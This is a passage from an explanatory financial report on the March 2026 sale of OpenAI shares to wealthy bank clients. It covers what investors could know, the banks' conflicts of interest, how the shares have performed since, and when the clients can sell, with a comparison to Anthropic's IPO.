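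The cost of access may be the more practical concern. In August, Robinhood launched a second fund, which focuses on start-ups linked to the Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator. Buyers in its offering paid a 4.5% sales charge, and the fund also charges a 2% yearly management fee and an incentive fee, according to Renaissance Capital (2026). An investor who put in $1,000 therefore paid $45 up front. The wealthier bank clients who bought OpenAI shares apparently paid no sales charge.

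## What could buyers know, and whose side were the banks on?

OpenAI could legally have sold its shares to the bank clients without showing them any financial statements. US securities law assumes that accredited investors can ask for the information they want and refuse to buy if they don't get it. What these clients saw therefore depended on what OpenAI chose to share and what the three banks insisted on.

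### What did OpenAI have to disclose?

The table compares the rules for an IPO by a company of OpenAI's size with those for a private placement in which every buyer is accredited.

| | IPO | Private placement |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Audited, normally with three years of results | No requirement |
| Risks | A section of the prospectus on the main risks | No requirement |
| Related-party deals | Deals above $120,000 in which a director, top executive or large shareholder has a material interest | No requirement |
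| Review | SEC staff can question the company before it sells any shares | No review |
| False statements | Buyers can sue the company even if it made an honest mistake | Buyers usually have to show that the seller knew or was reckless |

A *related party* is a person or company with enough influence over a business to affect the terms of its deals. Suppose Harrow Ovens, the invented bakery supplier, buys its steel from a firm that its chief executive owns. Investors would want to know, because Harrow may be paying too much. Harrow would have to describe the arrangement in an IPO prospectus, but not in a private placement.

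A company selling shares under Rule 506(b) must give any non-accredited buyer financial statements and other specified information, which is a good reason to sell only to accredited investors.

The ban on fraud applies to private sales as well as public ones. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a seller may not make a false statement about an important fact, or leave out a fact that buyers need to avoid being misled by what the seller told them. If Harrow says it has received 500 oven orders and doesn't mention that a customer has just cancelled 400 of them, it has probably broken the rule. It probably wouldn't break the rule by never mentioning orders at all, because the US Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, that silence alone does not violate this part of it.

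Once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you", Friar told the Associated Press in April, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). She also said OpenAI was already measuring its revenue the way a public company would. That may be true, but private investors had to take her word for it or check for themselves.

### What did OpenAI tell investors in March?

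OpenAI did give investors a good deal of information that the law did not require. On 23 March, eight days before the round closed, CNBC reported on a document resembling an IPO prospectus that the company had sent to prospective investors. It covered these risks, among others:

- OpenAI relied on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", and would suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership.
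- A conflict involving Taiwan could cut off its supply of chips.
- It had about $665 billion of estimated spending commitments for computing through 2030, as of December 2025.
- It faced three lawsuits from its co-founder Elon Musk or his company xAI, and at least 14 from ChatGPT users or their families over suicides and other harm.
- It was a public benefit corporation with a nonprofit parent, which is unusual for a company of its size.

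CNBC noted that the document did not name Altman among the risks and referred only to "Key Personnel". OpenAI's board had removed Altman for a few days in 2023, so the company's dependence on him was a real concern.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the document a standard legal-risk disclosure unrelated to an IPO, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. That is plausible, since companies often give private investors a long list of risks to make it harder for buyers to claim later that the seller hid one.

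The bank clients may well have received this document. CNBC's sources said "banking partners" were helping to raise the last part of the round, which included the individual tranche, but CNBC did not report who received copies. At least one bank reportedly opened a data room to clients, but nobody has published a list of its contents. It could have held full audited accounts or little more than a sales presentation.

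In its public announcement on 31 March, OpenAI chose much more favorable facts. Its revenue was $2 billion a month, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. Business customers supplied more than 40% of revenue, and OpenAI expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. An advertising trial had reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks.

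The announcement did not include a profit or loss, a cash balance or the size of the computing commitments. It also came after the round had closed, too late to help the bank clients decide.

### What did the accounts show?

Detailed financial figures leaked in June. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, which the Financial Times verified. The Information then reported first-quarter results from documents OpenAI had shared with its shareholders. Reuters could not immediately verify them, Dey (2026) noted in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*. 龙 (2026) gave a fuller summary in Chinese in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. The table combines these reports.

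| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 5.7 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the models) | 2.65 | 7.50 | 3.5 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 8.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 9.3 |

First-quarter revenue averaged $1.9 billion a month, so OpenAI's claim of $2 billion a month at the end of March looks accurate. But the company lost about $1.60 on its operations for every dollar of revenue, roughly the same as in 2025 and less than the $2.37 it lost in 2024.

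The near-eightfold rise in net losses in Zitron's headline, from $5.1 billion in 2024 to $38.5 billion in 2025, makes the business look worse than the operating figures do. The 2025 accounts included a $41.6 billion charge because certain investors' rights, which OpenAI had recorded as liabilities, had become more valuable. That increase counted as a loss, although the company paid out no cash. Operating losses rose 2.4 times while revenue rose 3.5 times.

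OpenAI's *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, was 39% in the first quarter. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* presents this as an improvement from 33% a year earlier. But the leaked annual accounts imply about 43% for 2025, so the margin may have fallen since the end of the year, unless the two sets of documents define costs differently.

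The cash figures also indicate that the bank clients' $3 billion had probably reached OpenAI by 31 March. According to 龙, OpenAI's cash and securities grew from $40 billion at the end of December to more than $73 billion at the end of March. It burned $3.7 billion over the quarter, so about $37 billion must have come in. Amazon's first $15 billion, Nvidia's $10 billion and $12 billion from everyone outside the three anchors, including the bank clients, would add up to that amount. SoftBank's first payment arrived a day later. However, the figures are rounded, and other money may have come in.

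Buyers in March could not have seen final results for that quarter because it had not ended. OpenAI could have shown them its 2025 accounts if the auditors had finished by then, but the audit date is not public.

In *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) thought the leaked figures mostly confirmed what people already believed about OpenAI's spending. That is probably true of professional investors. A private client who had read only the March announcement might have been more surprised that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion.

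### The $665 billion of commitments

At the end of March, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and its capital spending for the quarter was only $46 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. It kept these numbers low by renting most of its computing power from other companies. Most of the roughly $665 billion it had agreed to spend did not appear on its balance sheet.

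This is normal accounting. If Harrow signs a contract to buy $5 million of steel over five years, it doesn't owe the money until the steel arrives, so the $5 million is not a debt. But Harrow may still have to pay if customers stop buying ovens. Investors who look only at its debts would miss its largest obligation.

OpenAI's commitments averaged $133 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, about ten times its 2025 revenue. The total commitments figure was slightly out of date when the bank clients bought, because it was from December, before OpenAI agreed in February to spend another $100 billion with Amazon over eight years.

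Rolfes's April total of $1.15 trillion was the sum of announced deals with seven suppliers. It doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's figure, which stops at 2030, because some announced deals may run longer or be less binding than they sounded. Rolfes calculated that the contract with Oracle alone would cost $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue OpenAI expected that year.

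Rolfes also argued that the commitments "do not flex downward" if revenue disappoints. In a statement quoted by IFR, a capital markets publication, OpenAI described its contracts as flexible across suppliers and types of hardware. The contracts are not public, and being able to switch suppliers would not by itself let OpenAI spend less. IFR also cited bank projections that more than $80 billion of deferred commitments would fall due in 2026. But OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, well below the pace implied by its own forecast of $25 billion for the year.

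That burn was low partly because OpenAI paid some of its costs in stock. It gave employees more than $2.3 billion of stock in the quarter. It also paid suppliers $488 million in stock for computing, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Paying in stock saves cash but reduces existing shareholders' percentage of the company.

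OpenAI needs very fast growth to meet its commitments. The Next Web reported that the company forecast its advertising revenue would rise from $2.4 billion in 2026 to $102 billion in 2030. The advertising group WPP expected the whole market for ads in AI search and chatbots, including Google's share, to be worth about $101 billion that year. OpenAI may have shown its forecast to the banks' clients, but no one has reported that it did.

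### Deals with related parties

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was also its largest known supplier. Zitron reports that OpenAI recorded $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft in 2025, just over half of all its costs. The Next Web reports that in the first quarter of 2026, related parties such as Microsoft received about 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. 新智元 reports that related parties received 45% of OpenAI's total spending that quarter and provided $758 million of its revenue, which would be about 13%.

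Such deals need not hurt other shareholders. Microsoft had computing capacity that OpenAI needed, and few other companies could have supplied as much. But an investor that sells computing to OpenAI can gain from a high price even if it hurts OpenAI's profits, while a bank client gains only if OpenAI does well. Revenue from investors is also weaker evidence of demand than revenue from unrelated customers.

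IPO rules also cover executives' outside investments. 新智元 relays a Wall Street Journal report that at least ten companies in which Altman had invested heavily had made deals with OpenAI or were in talks with it. OpenAI's prospectus would have to describe any such deal above $120,000 in which Altman had a material interest, but the banks' clients had no guarantee of getting similar information.

Many of these figures come from The Information's *OpenAI's Light Balance Sheet Could Face a Hard Look Before IPO*. 新智元 says they are from the S-1 that OpenAI filed confidentially in June, while The Next Web says The Information reviewed OpenAI's financial statements. The Next Web's account seems more likely, because OpenAI had been sending financial documents to its shareholders. CNBC had published the $665 billion figure in March, so that figure did not first become public through the S-1.

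A bank client might not have received the documents sent to shareholders. If the shareholder was a bank's SPV, the SPV's manager would decide what to pass on to clients, subject to any confidentiality terms.

### What rights came with the shares?

OpenAI has not published what rights the bank clients' shares carry. Its certificate of incorporation from October 2025 authorised 17.87 billion common shares and about 5.52 billion preferred shares in several series, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Those are upper limits and do not show how many shares OpenAI had issued. Buyers that spring got different kinds of shares. ARK's funds bought preferred stock, and Robinhood's fund bought common stock.

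Preferred shareholders usually have a *liquidation preference*, which is a right to be paid before common shareholders when the company is sold. It normally covers the price they paid for their shares. Suppose Harrow's investors paid $2 million for preferred shares that make up 20% of the company, and a rival then buys Harrow for $6 million. A 20% share would be worth $1.2 million, but the preference lets the investors take $2 million. If the rival pays $20 million instead, they do better by converting to common stock and taking 20%, or $4 million.

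If the bank clients have this preference, it could make a large difference in a forced sale. At a price of $400 billion, their 0.35% would be worth about $1.4 billion as common stock, while a standard preference would return their full $3 billion. But if OpenAI failed, lenders and suppliers would be paid before any shareholders, and OpenAI has promised suppliers enormous sums. The preference would also disappear in an IPO if the bank clients' shares convert to common stock, as SoftBank's do, so it would not protect them from a low IPO price.

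The shares are unlikely to carry a vote on directors. The certificate restricts OpenAI from creating new shares with such a vote, except for Class B common stock, according to a memorandum between the company and the California Attorney General (2025). The Foundation appoints the whole board in any case. If the clients own their shares through an SPV, its manager would normally cast any votes on other matters.

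The Foundation's control could cost shareholders money. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation can veto the release of new models, so it could hold back a profitable product it considered unsafe. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, reads the certificate as putting the charitable mission ahead of profit. On that reading, directors who favoured safety over revenue would be doing their job, and shareholders would have little ground to complain.

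Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance profit, the public benefit and other people's interests. But until the company lists, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of its shares. All the bank clients combined own about a sixth of that.

### What did the banks stand to gain?

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sold OpenAI's shares to their clients while also doing business with OpenAI. All three had helped provide its $4.7 billion credit line. Goldman and Morgan Stanley later led preparations for its IPO, and JPMorgan was discussing a role in late May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Said to Discuss Adding Citigroup, JPMorgan to IPO Lineup* (2026). It is not clear whether OpenAI had promised any of them IPO work when they sold the shares in March, but all three could see that an IPO was coming.

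Each bank therefore served both OpenAI, which wanted to sell many shares at a valuation of $852 billion, and individual investors, who wanted a low price and an honest opinion on whether to buy at all. A banker who advised too many clients against buying might have hurt the bank's chances of winning a large fee.

The underwriting fee from an IPO could have been far larger than any fee the banks gave up on the private sale. As an illustration, if OpenAI raised $50 billion in an IPO and paid its underwriters 1%, they would share $500 million, compared with $30 million from a 1% placement fee on the individual tranche. That difference shows why a bank might sell OpenAI's shares without charging a fee.

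The credit line gave the banks another, weaker incentive to sell the shares. New money from shareholders makes a company safer to lend to, so the banks gained slightly as lenders when their clients invested. But OpenAI had not drawn on the credit line, and $3 billion was a small part of the round, so the sale would have made little difference to the banks' risk.

The banks also had reason to treat clients well, because a rich family pays its bank year after year and may leave if the bank sells it a bad investment. Staff may also have had less reason to push the shares than in an ordinary private placement, because clients apparently paid no fees. No published evidence shows that any of the three banks misled a client about OpenAI.

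Banks normally manage these conflicts in several ways:

- They disclose them in the offering documents, so that a client can discount the bank's enthusiasm.
- They keep *information barriers* between departments, so that a wealth adviser cannot use confidential information from the bankers who lend to the company.
- A committee that does not depend on the sale reviews the investment before advisers offer it.
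- They may invest their own money on the same terms.

The banks that lent to OpenAI probably received its confidential accounts, as lenders usually do, but information barriers may have prevented their advisers from seeing those accounts. A bank's lending staff could therefore know much more about OpenAI than the advisers who were selling its shares to clients.

JPMorgan's research department had been writing about OpenAI since July 2025, but its reports on private companies contain no ratings, price targets or estimates, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Adds Private Firms to Research Starting With OpenAI* (2025). Clients who read the reports could learn about the business, but not whether JPMorgan's analysts thought it was worth $852 billion.

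### Were the banks giving advice?

A bank's duties to a client depend on whether it gives advice. The table shows the main differences under US rules.

| What the bank does | Must it consider whether the investment suits the client? | What must it do about conflicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises as a *fiduciary*, someone who must put the client's interests first | Yes | Remove them, or explain them well enough for the client to give informed consent |
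| Recommends the investment as a broker | Yes | Disclose them and limit incentives that could sway its staff |
| Offers the investment without a recommendation | Generally no | Fewer specific duties, but it may not mislead the client |

Suppose a client with $10 million wants to put $5 million into Harrow. A bank acting as a fiduciary should warn that this is too much to risk on one company whose shares are hard to sell, and should disclose that the bank hopes to run Harrow's IPO. A bank that only offers access can process the order. Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's rule for brokers' recommendations, covers individuals however rich they are.

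When Goldman and Morgan Stanley sold Anthropic shares in February, Goldman invested alongside its clients, while Morgan Stanley did not act as a fiduciary and offered the shares without recommending them, Private Banker International reported. Goldman's spokesperson said the bank usually acts as a fiduciary in such deals and gives wealth clients the same "deep due diligence" as its institutional funds. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson stressed its low fees and described the access as "similar to what institutions receive".

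Each defence has some merit. Goldman charged much more for Anthropic, but its clients were also paying it to examine the company and take responsibility for the advice. Morgan Stanley's clients paid less and had to judge the shares for themselves, which may suit an investor with $20 million and their own lawyer. Investing alongside its clients gave Goldman a reason to choose carefully, but a bank could still earn more from IPO fees than it lost on a small stake.

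None of the three banks has said publicly which role it played in the OpenAI sale. Goldman may have given its usual advice for free, or dropped its usual fee because it was offering only access. Morgan Stanley probably repeated its approach from a few weeks earlier. JPMorgan's approach is harder to guess because the report on Anthropic did not cover the bank.

US regulators look at what a broker actually tells the client, so a message urging a particular person to buy can count as a recommendation even if the bank's paperwork describes the sale as access only. A client who lost money on OpenAI might therefore have a stronger claim based on what a broker said on the phone than on any document in the data room.

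## How has the investment done, and when can buyers sell?

By November 2026 the bank clients had gained roughly 40% to 47% on paper, judging by the price of the new shares OpenAI was then selling. There is no public record that any of them had a chance to sell. OpenAI had put off its IPO, and its new funding round was short of buyers at the higher price.

### The IPO that didn't come in 2026

When the bank clients bought, Axios expected OpenAI to list within months. On 8 June OpenAI announced it had confidentially submitted an S-1. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's accounts before the public sees them, without committing the company to a listing date. OpenAI's statement said, "We have not decided on timing yet; it may be a while" (reproduced in MoneyWeek's *OpenAI starts IPO process with SEC filing*, 2026). The company also said some of its plans would be easier to carry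 out while it was private.

In August Friar told employees that Anthropic might go public as early as September and that OpenAI was "running our own race", according to *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026). OpenAI would list in 2027 at the earliest. By mid-September Altman had also ruled out an IPO in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. The latest plan is to list in the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report of 1 December summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

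The delay postponed the bank clients' most likely chance to sell. It also led OpenAI to return to private investors, so there is a newer share price to compare with March's.

### What did OpenAI raise in November?

Accounts differ on the valuation OpenAI first sought. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that in mid-September investors were offering $1.2 trillion while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. Bloomberg reported an initial plan to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Friar said on television that the higher figure came from a media report, not from OpenAI. But six people familiar with the fundraising told the Financial Times that the company had sought at least $1.4 trillion, so it very probably asked for more than it got.

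OpenAI first lowered the valuation, then the amount it sought to raise. On 22 October it was still seeking up to $30 billion, now at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and was presenting the money as an opportunistic "bridge" to a possible IPO, according to a CNBC report relayed by 金融界's *OpenAI接近完成新一轮融资，估值约1.25万亿美元* (2026). Two weeks later, after a sell-off in AI stocks had made investors more cautious, the maximum was $20 billion.

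OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November. On 12 November, a social media post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited CNBC as reporting a total of $15 billion. The Financial Times reported about $11 billion on 1 December and added that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. CNBC may have included money that was promised but not yet paid, or the Financial Times may have counted only the first batch of payments. The $11 billion figure is safer because two news organisations reported it more than three weeks apart.

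The $1.25 trillion is a pre-money valuation. CNBC described it that way in October, and Friar confirmed it in a television interview, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, the post-money valuation will be $1.27 trillion.

### Did individuals get another offer?

In early November, Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was working with investment banks to raise more money from wealthy people and retail investors, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). The article doesn't name the banks or give a fundraising target.

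One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had expressed interest in the new round. In March, by contrast, individuals bought three times what OpenAI had planned to sell them. But this is one unnamed person's experience. The adviser may not work at any of the three banks, and Faisal's summary does not say how many clients the adviser has. OpenAI has not published a figure for individuals in the new round.

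That lack of interest could make it harder for the clients who bought in March to sell their shares privately, because people like them are among the most likely buyers.

### How much have the shares gained?

OpenAI's valuation rose by 47% between the two rounds, from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion. Friar said the new price was almost 50% higher than March's. But a rise in valuation can overstate earlier buyers' gains, because selling new shares also raises a company's valuation.

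Harrow Ovens, the invented bakery supplier, had 1 million shares worth $10 each after its first round, for a post-money valuation of $10 million. If it later sells 500,000 new shares at $12, it will have 1.5 million shares and a post-money valuation of $18 million, which is 80% higher. But the first investors' shares will have gained only 20%. The new investors' cash accounts for $6 million of the $8 million increase in valuation.

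OpenAI's 47% is less misleading than Harrow's 80%, because it compares a post-money valuation with a later pre-money one. The March valuation of $852 billion included every share sold in that round, even those that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had not yet paid for. The November valuation of $1.25 trillion excludes the shares sold that month. The two valuations therefore cover the same shares, except for any that OpenAI issued or bought back in between. Ehsan treats the percentage as approximate because the basis of the March figure is unclear, but OpenAI's own figures show that it was post-money.

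To calculate a return, we need the share price in both rounds. The Gracia Group, a consulting firm whose principal is also a registered broker, lists $687.69 as the price in the March round. Vested Finance, a company that sells stakes in private companies, gives the same price for Series C stock on 31 March.

ARK's purchase strongly supports the $687.69 price, though no fund filing is available to confirm it. ARK's three funds reportedly bought 348,995 Series C units, which would cost $240,000,372 at that price, almost exactly the reported $240 million. The unit count and the total come from different news accounts, so a wrong price would be unlikely to make them match so closely. The bank clients probably paid $687.69 too, if they bought the same stock as ARK on the same terms.

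The November share price has not been published. We can estimate it by dividing the $1.25 trillion valuation by the number of shares just before the round. At $687.69 a share, the March valuation implies about 1.24 billion shares. The table shows how the estimate changes if OpenAI issued more shares between the rounds.

| Increase in shares between the rounds | Estimated November price | Gain since March | Value of a $1 million stake |
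|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,009 | 46.7% | $1.47 million |
| 2% | $989 | 43.8% | $1.44 million |
| 5% | $961 | 39.7% | $1.40 million |

The actual increase in the share count was probably near the top of the table. In the first quarter, OpenAI gave employees and suppliers about $2.8 billion of stock, or about 0.33% of the company at the March valuation. Seven more months at that pace would add about 0.8%. The $7 billion employee buyback in August would have removed about the same amount if OpenAI cancelled the shares. An increase of 5% would have required about $43 billion of new stock at the March price. OpenAI could have issued that much without announcing it, for example to buy other companies, but nothing published suggests it did.

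On these assumptions, the bank clients' $3 billion was worth between $4.2 billion and $4.4 billion in November. The estimate also assumes that the clients' shares were worth as much as the new investors' shares. If the November buyers received better rights, such as being paid before earlier shareholders if the company is sold, part of the price they paid was for those rights.

### Could a client get that price?

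An investor can normally sell a listed share worth $1,009 for about that much within seconds, but a bank client cannot count on getting $1,009. The November price is what a few institutions agreed to pay OpenAI for new shares, and none of them offered to buy shares from anyone else.

Press reports named seven investors in the new round: Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, MGX, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund. All except Founders Fund had also taken part in the March round. Existing shareholders know the company well, but they benefit when a new round raises the value of what they already own. The clearest example is SoftBank, whose stake of about 13% gained some $50 billion on paper between the two rounds, several times what all investors together had put into the new one by early November. The adviser who spoke to the Financial Times described "lots of arm twisting" with existing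 investors.

The price still had a real basis, since the investors paid $11 billion in cash and OpenAI had grown since March. It reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million, and said its annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter. It has told investors to expect $105 billion in revenue in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. But its operating loss also grew, from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to about $13.5 billion in the third.

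Private shares often sell below the last round's price because buyers want compensation for being unable to resell them freely. Discounts of 10% to 30% are common, according to *OpenAI Buys TBPN* in Augment Pulse, a newsletter from the broker Augment, although shares in the most sought-after companies can sell at a premium. Bids for OpenAI in April were about 10% below the round price. A client who could sell at 10% below $1,009 would have gained 32% since March. At a 30% discount, the gain would be less than 3%, and if OpenAI had also issued 5% more shares, the client would lose about 2%.

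An IPO could also set a lower price. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood towards AI improves. The bank clients have some protection because they bought well below that valuation. If OpenAI completes its $20 billion round and issues no other shares, the clients would break even at an IPO valuation of about $866 billion, not counting the money raised in the IPO. That is almost a third below OpenAI's November valuation.

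### When can the bank clients sell?

Shareholders in a private company usually have three ways to turn their shares into cash. The table's last column is based on public reports, so it could omit a private arrangement between OpenAI and a client.

| Way to sell | How it works | Open to the bank clients by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved transfer | The client finds a buyer, and OpenAI agrees to the sale in writing | Possible in principle, but no reported case |
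| Tender offer | The company arranges for holders to sell at a set price during a set period | No reported offer to them |
| IPO | The shares begin trading, and holders can sell after any lock-up ends | No |

An approved transfer is the only one of the three that a client can start, but OpenAI can refuse it. A client who owns part of an SPV would probably need the manager's agreement as well. Under the SEC's Rule 144, buyers of restricted shares in a private company must also generally wait a year before reselling them to the public, which means until 31 March 2027 for shares bought and paid for on 31 March 2026. A private sale to another wealthy investor could happen sooner under a different exemption.

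In a *tender offer*, the company chooses who may sell, how much and at what price. The money can come from the company or outside investors. If holders offer more shares than the buyers want, the company normally accepts only part of each person's offer. OpenAI has used tender offers for years to let staff sell shares. Fortune (2024) mentions an early one at a valuation of $86 billion, about a tenth of the valuation at which the bank clients bought.

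OpenAI's August buyback of shares from staff was the closest thing to a tender offer since the bank sale. It did not include the bank clients, who would only have got their money back if it had, because OpenAI paid the March price.

The remaining option is an IPO, but the clients might not be able to sell on the first day. Existing shareholders normally agree to a *lock-up*, a period after the listing when they may not sell, so that early investors don't push the price down by selling large numbers of shares at once. A lock-up usually lasts about 180 days, although some companies release shares in stages. OpenAI has not published its lock-up terms or said whether they would cover the bank clients.

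If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 and uses a standard lock-up, the bank clients could first sell between the end of June and late December 2027. By then they would have held their shares for 15 to 21 months. The share price could move a lot during the lock-up, while the clients are unable to sell. Those who hold through an SPV might wait slightly longer, because the manager would first have to distribute or sell the shares.

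### How did Anthropic's February investors do?

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, partly from wealthy clients of Goldman and Morgan Stanley. It listed on 19 November and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion. Dividing the second valuation by the first suggests that the February investors had 4.6 times their money. The true multiple is significantly smaller because Anthropic raised so much by issuing new shares in between.

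Consider investors who owned 1% of Anthropic after the February round, a stake worth $3.8 billion:

- Anthropic then raised another $65 billion in a round that Cravath (2026), a law firm, calls its Series H. MoneyWeek put the company's valuation at $965 billion in June. If that was the post-money figure, the new investors took 6.7% of the company and the 1% stake shrank to about 0.93%.
- In the IPO, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, about 6.2% of the company. The stake fell to about 0.87%.
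- At the end of the first day, 0.87% of $1.75 trillion was worth about $15.3 billion, or 4 times the original $3.8 billion.

Shares issued to employees and others would lower the multiple further, to about 3.7 if they added 10% to the total. The calculation also assumes that both valuations count shares the same way. Private valuations usually include employees' unused stock options, while stock market values often leave them out. That difference would make the investors' gain look smaller than it was.

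Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price within a week, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, Fortune, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), or roughly $120. At that price, the February investors had about 4.5 to 5 times their money before fees.

A client who put $1 million into Anthropic in February therefore had a stake worth at least $4.5 million in early December, compared with about $1.4 million to $1.5 million for a client who put the same amount into OpenAI in March. On the terms Goldman proposed for Anthropic, a client with a $4.5 million stake would owe about $620,000 in fees, nearly all of it carry (a share of the profit), but would still be far ahead of OpenAI's buyers, who apparently paid no fees. Morgan Stanley's client would have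 paid $10,000 in fees.

OpenAI's value is also harder to check than Anthropic's. Anthropic's price comes from daily trading on a stock exchange, while OpenAI's comes from a round for which it was still seeking investors. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, points out that investors can now compare the two prices. The comparison is unfavourable to OpenAI. Anthropic's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $567 million, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's listing at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion first expected, had made OpenAI's price harder to defend.

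Even so, Anthropic's February investors may not have been able to sell either. A standard 180-day lock-up would last until 18 May 2027, and the share price could fall a long way before then.
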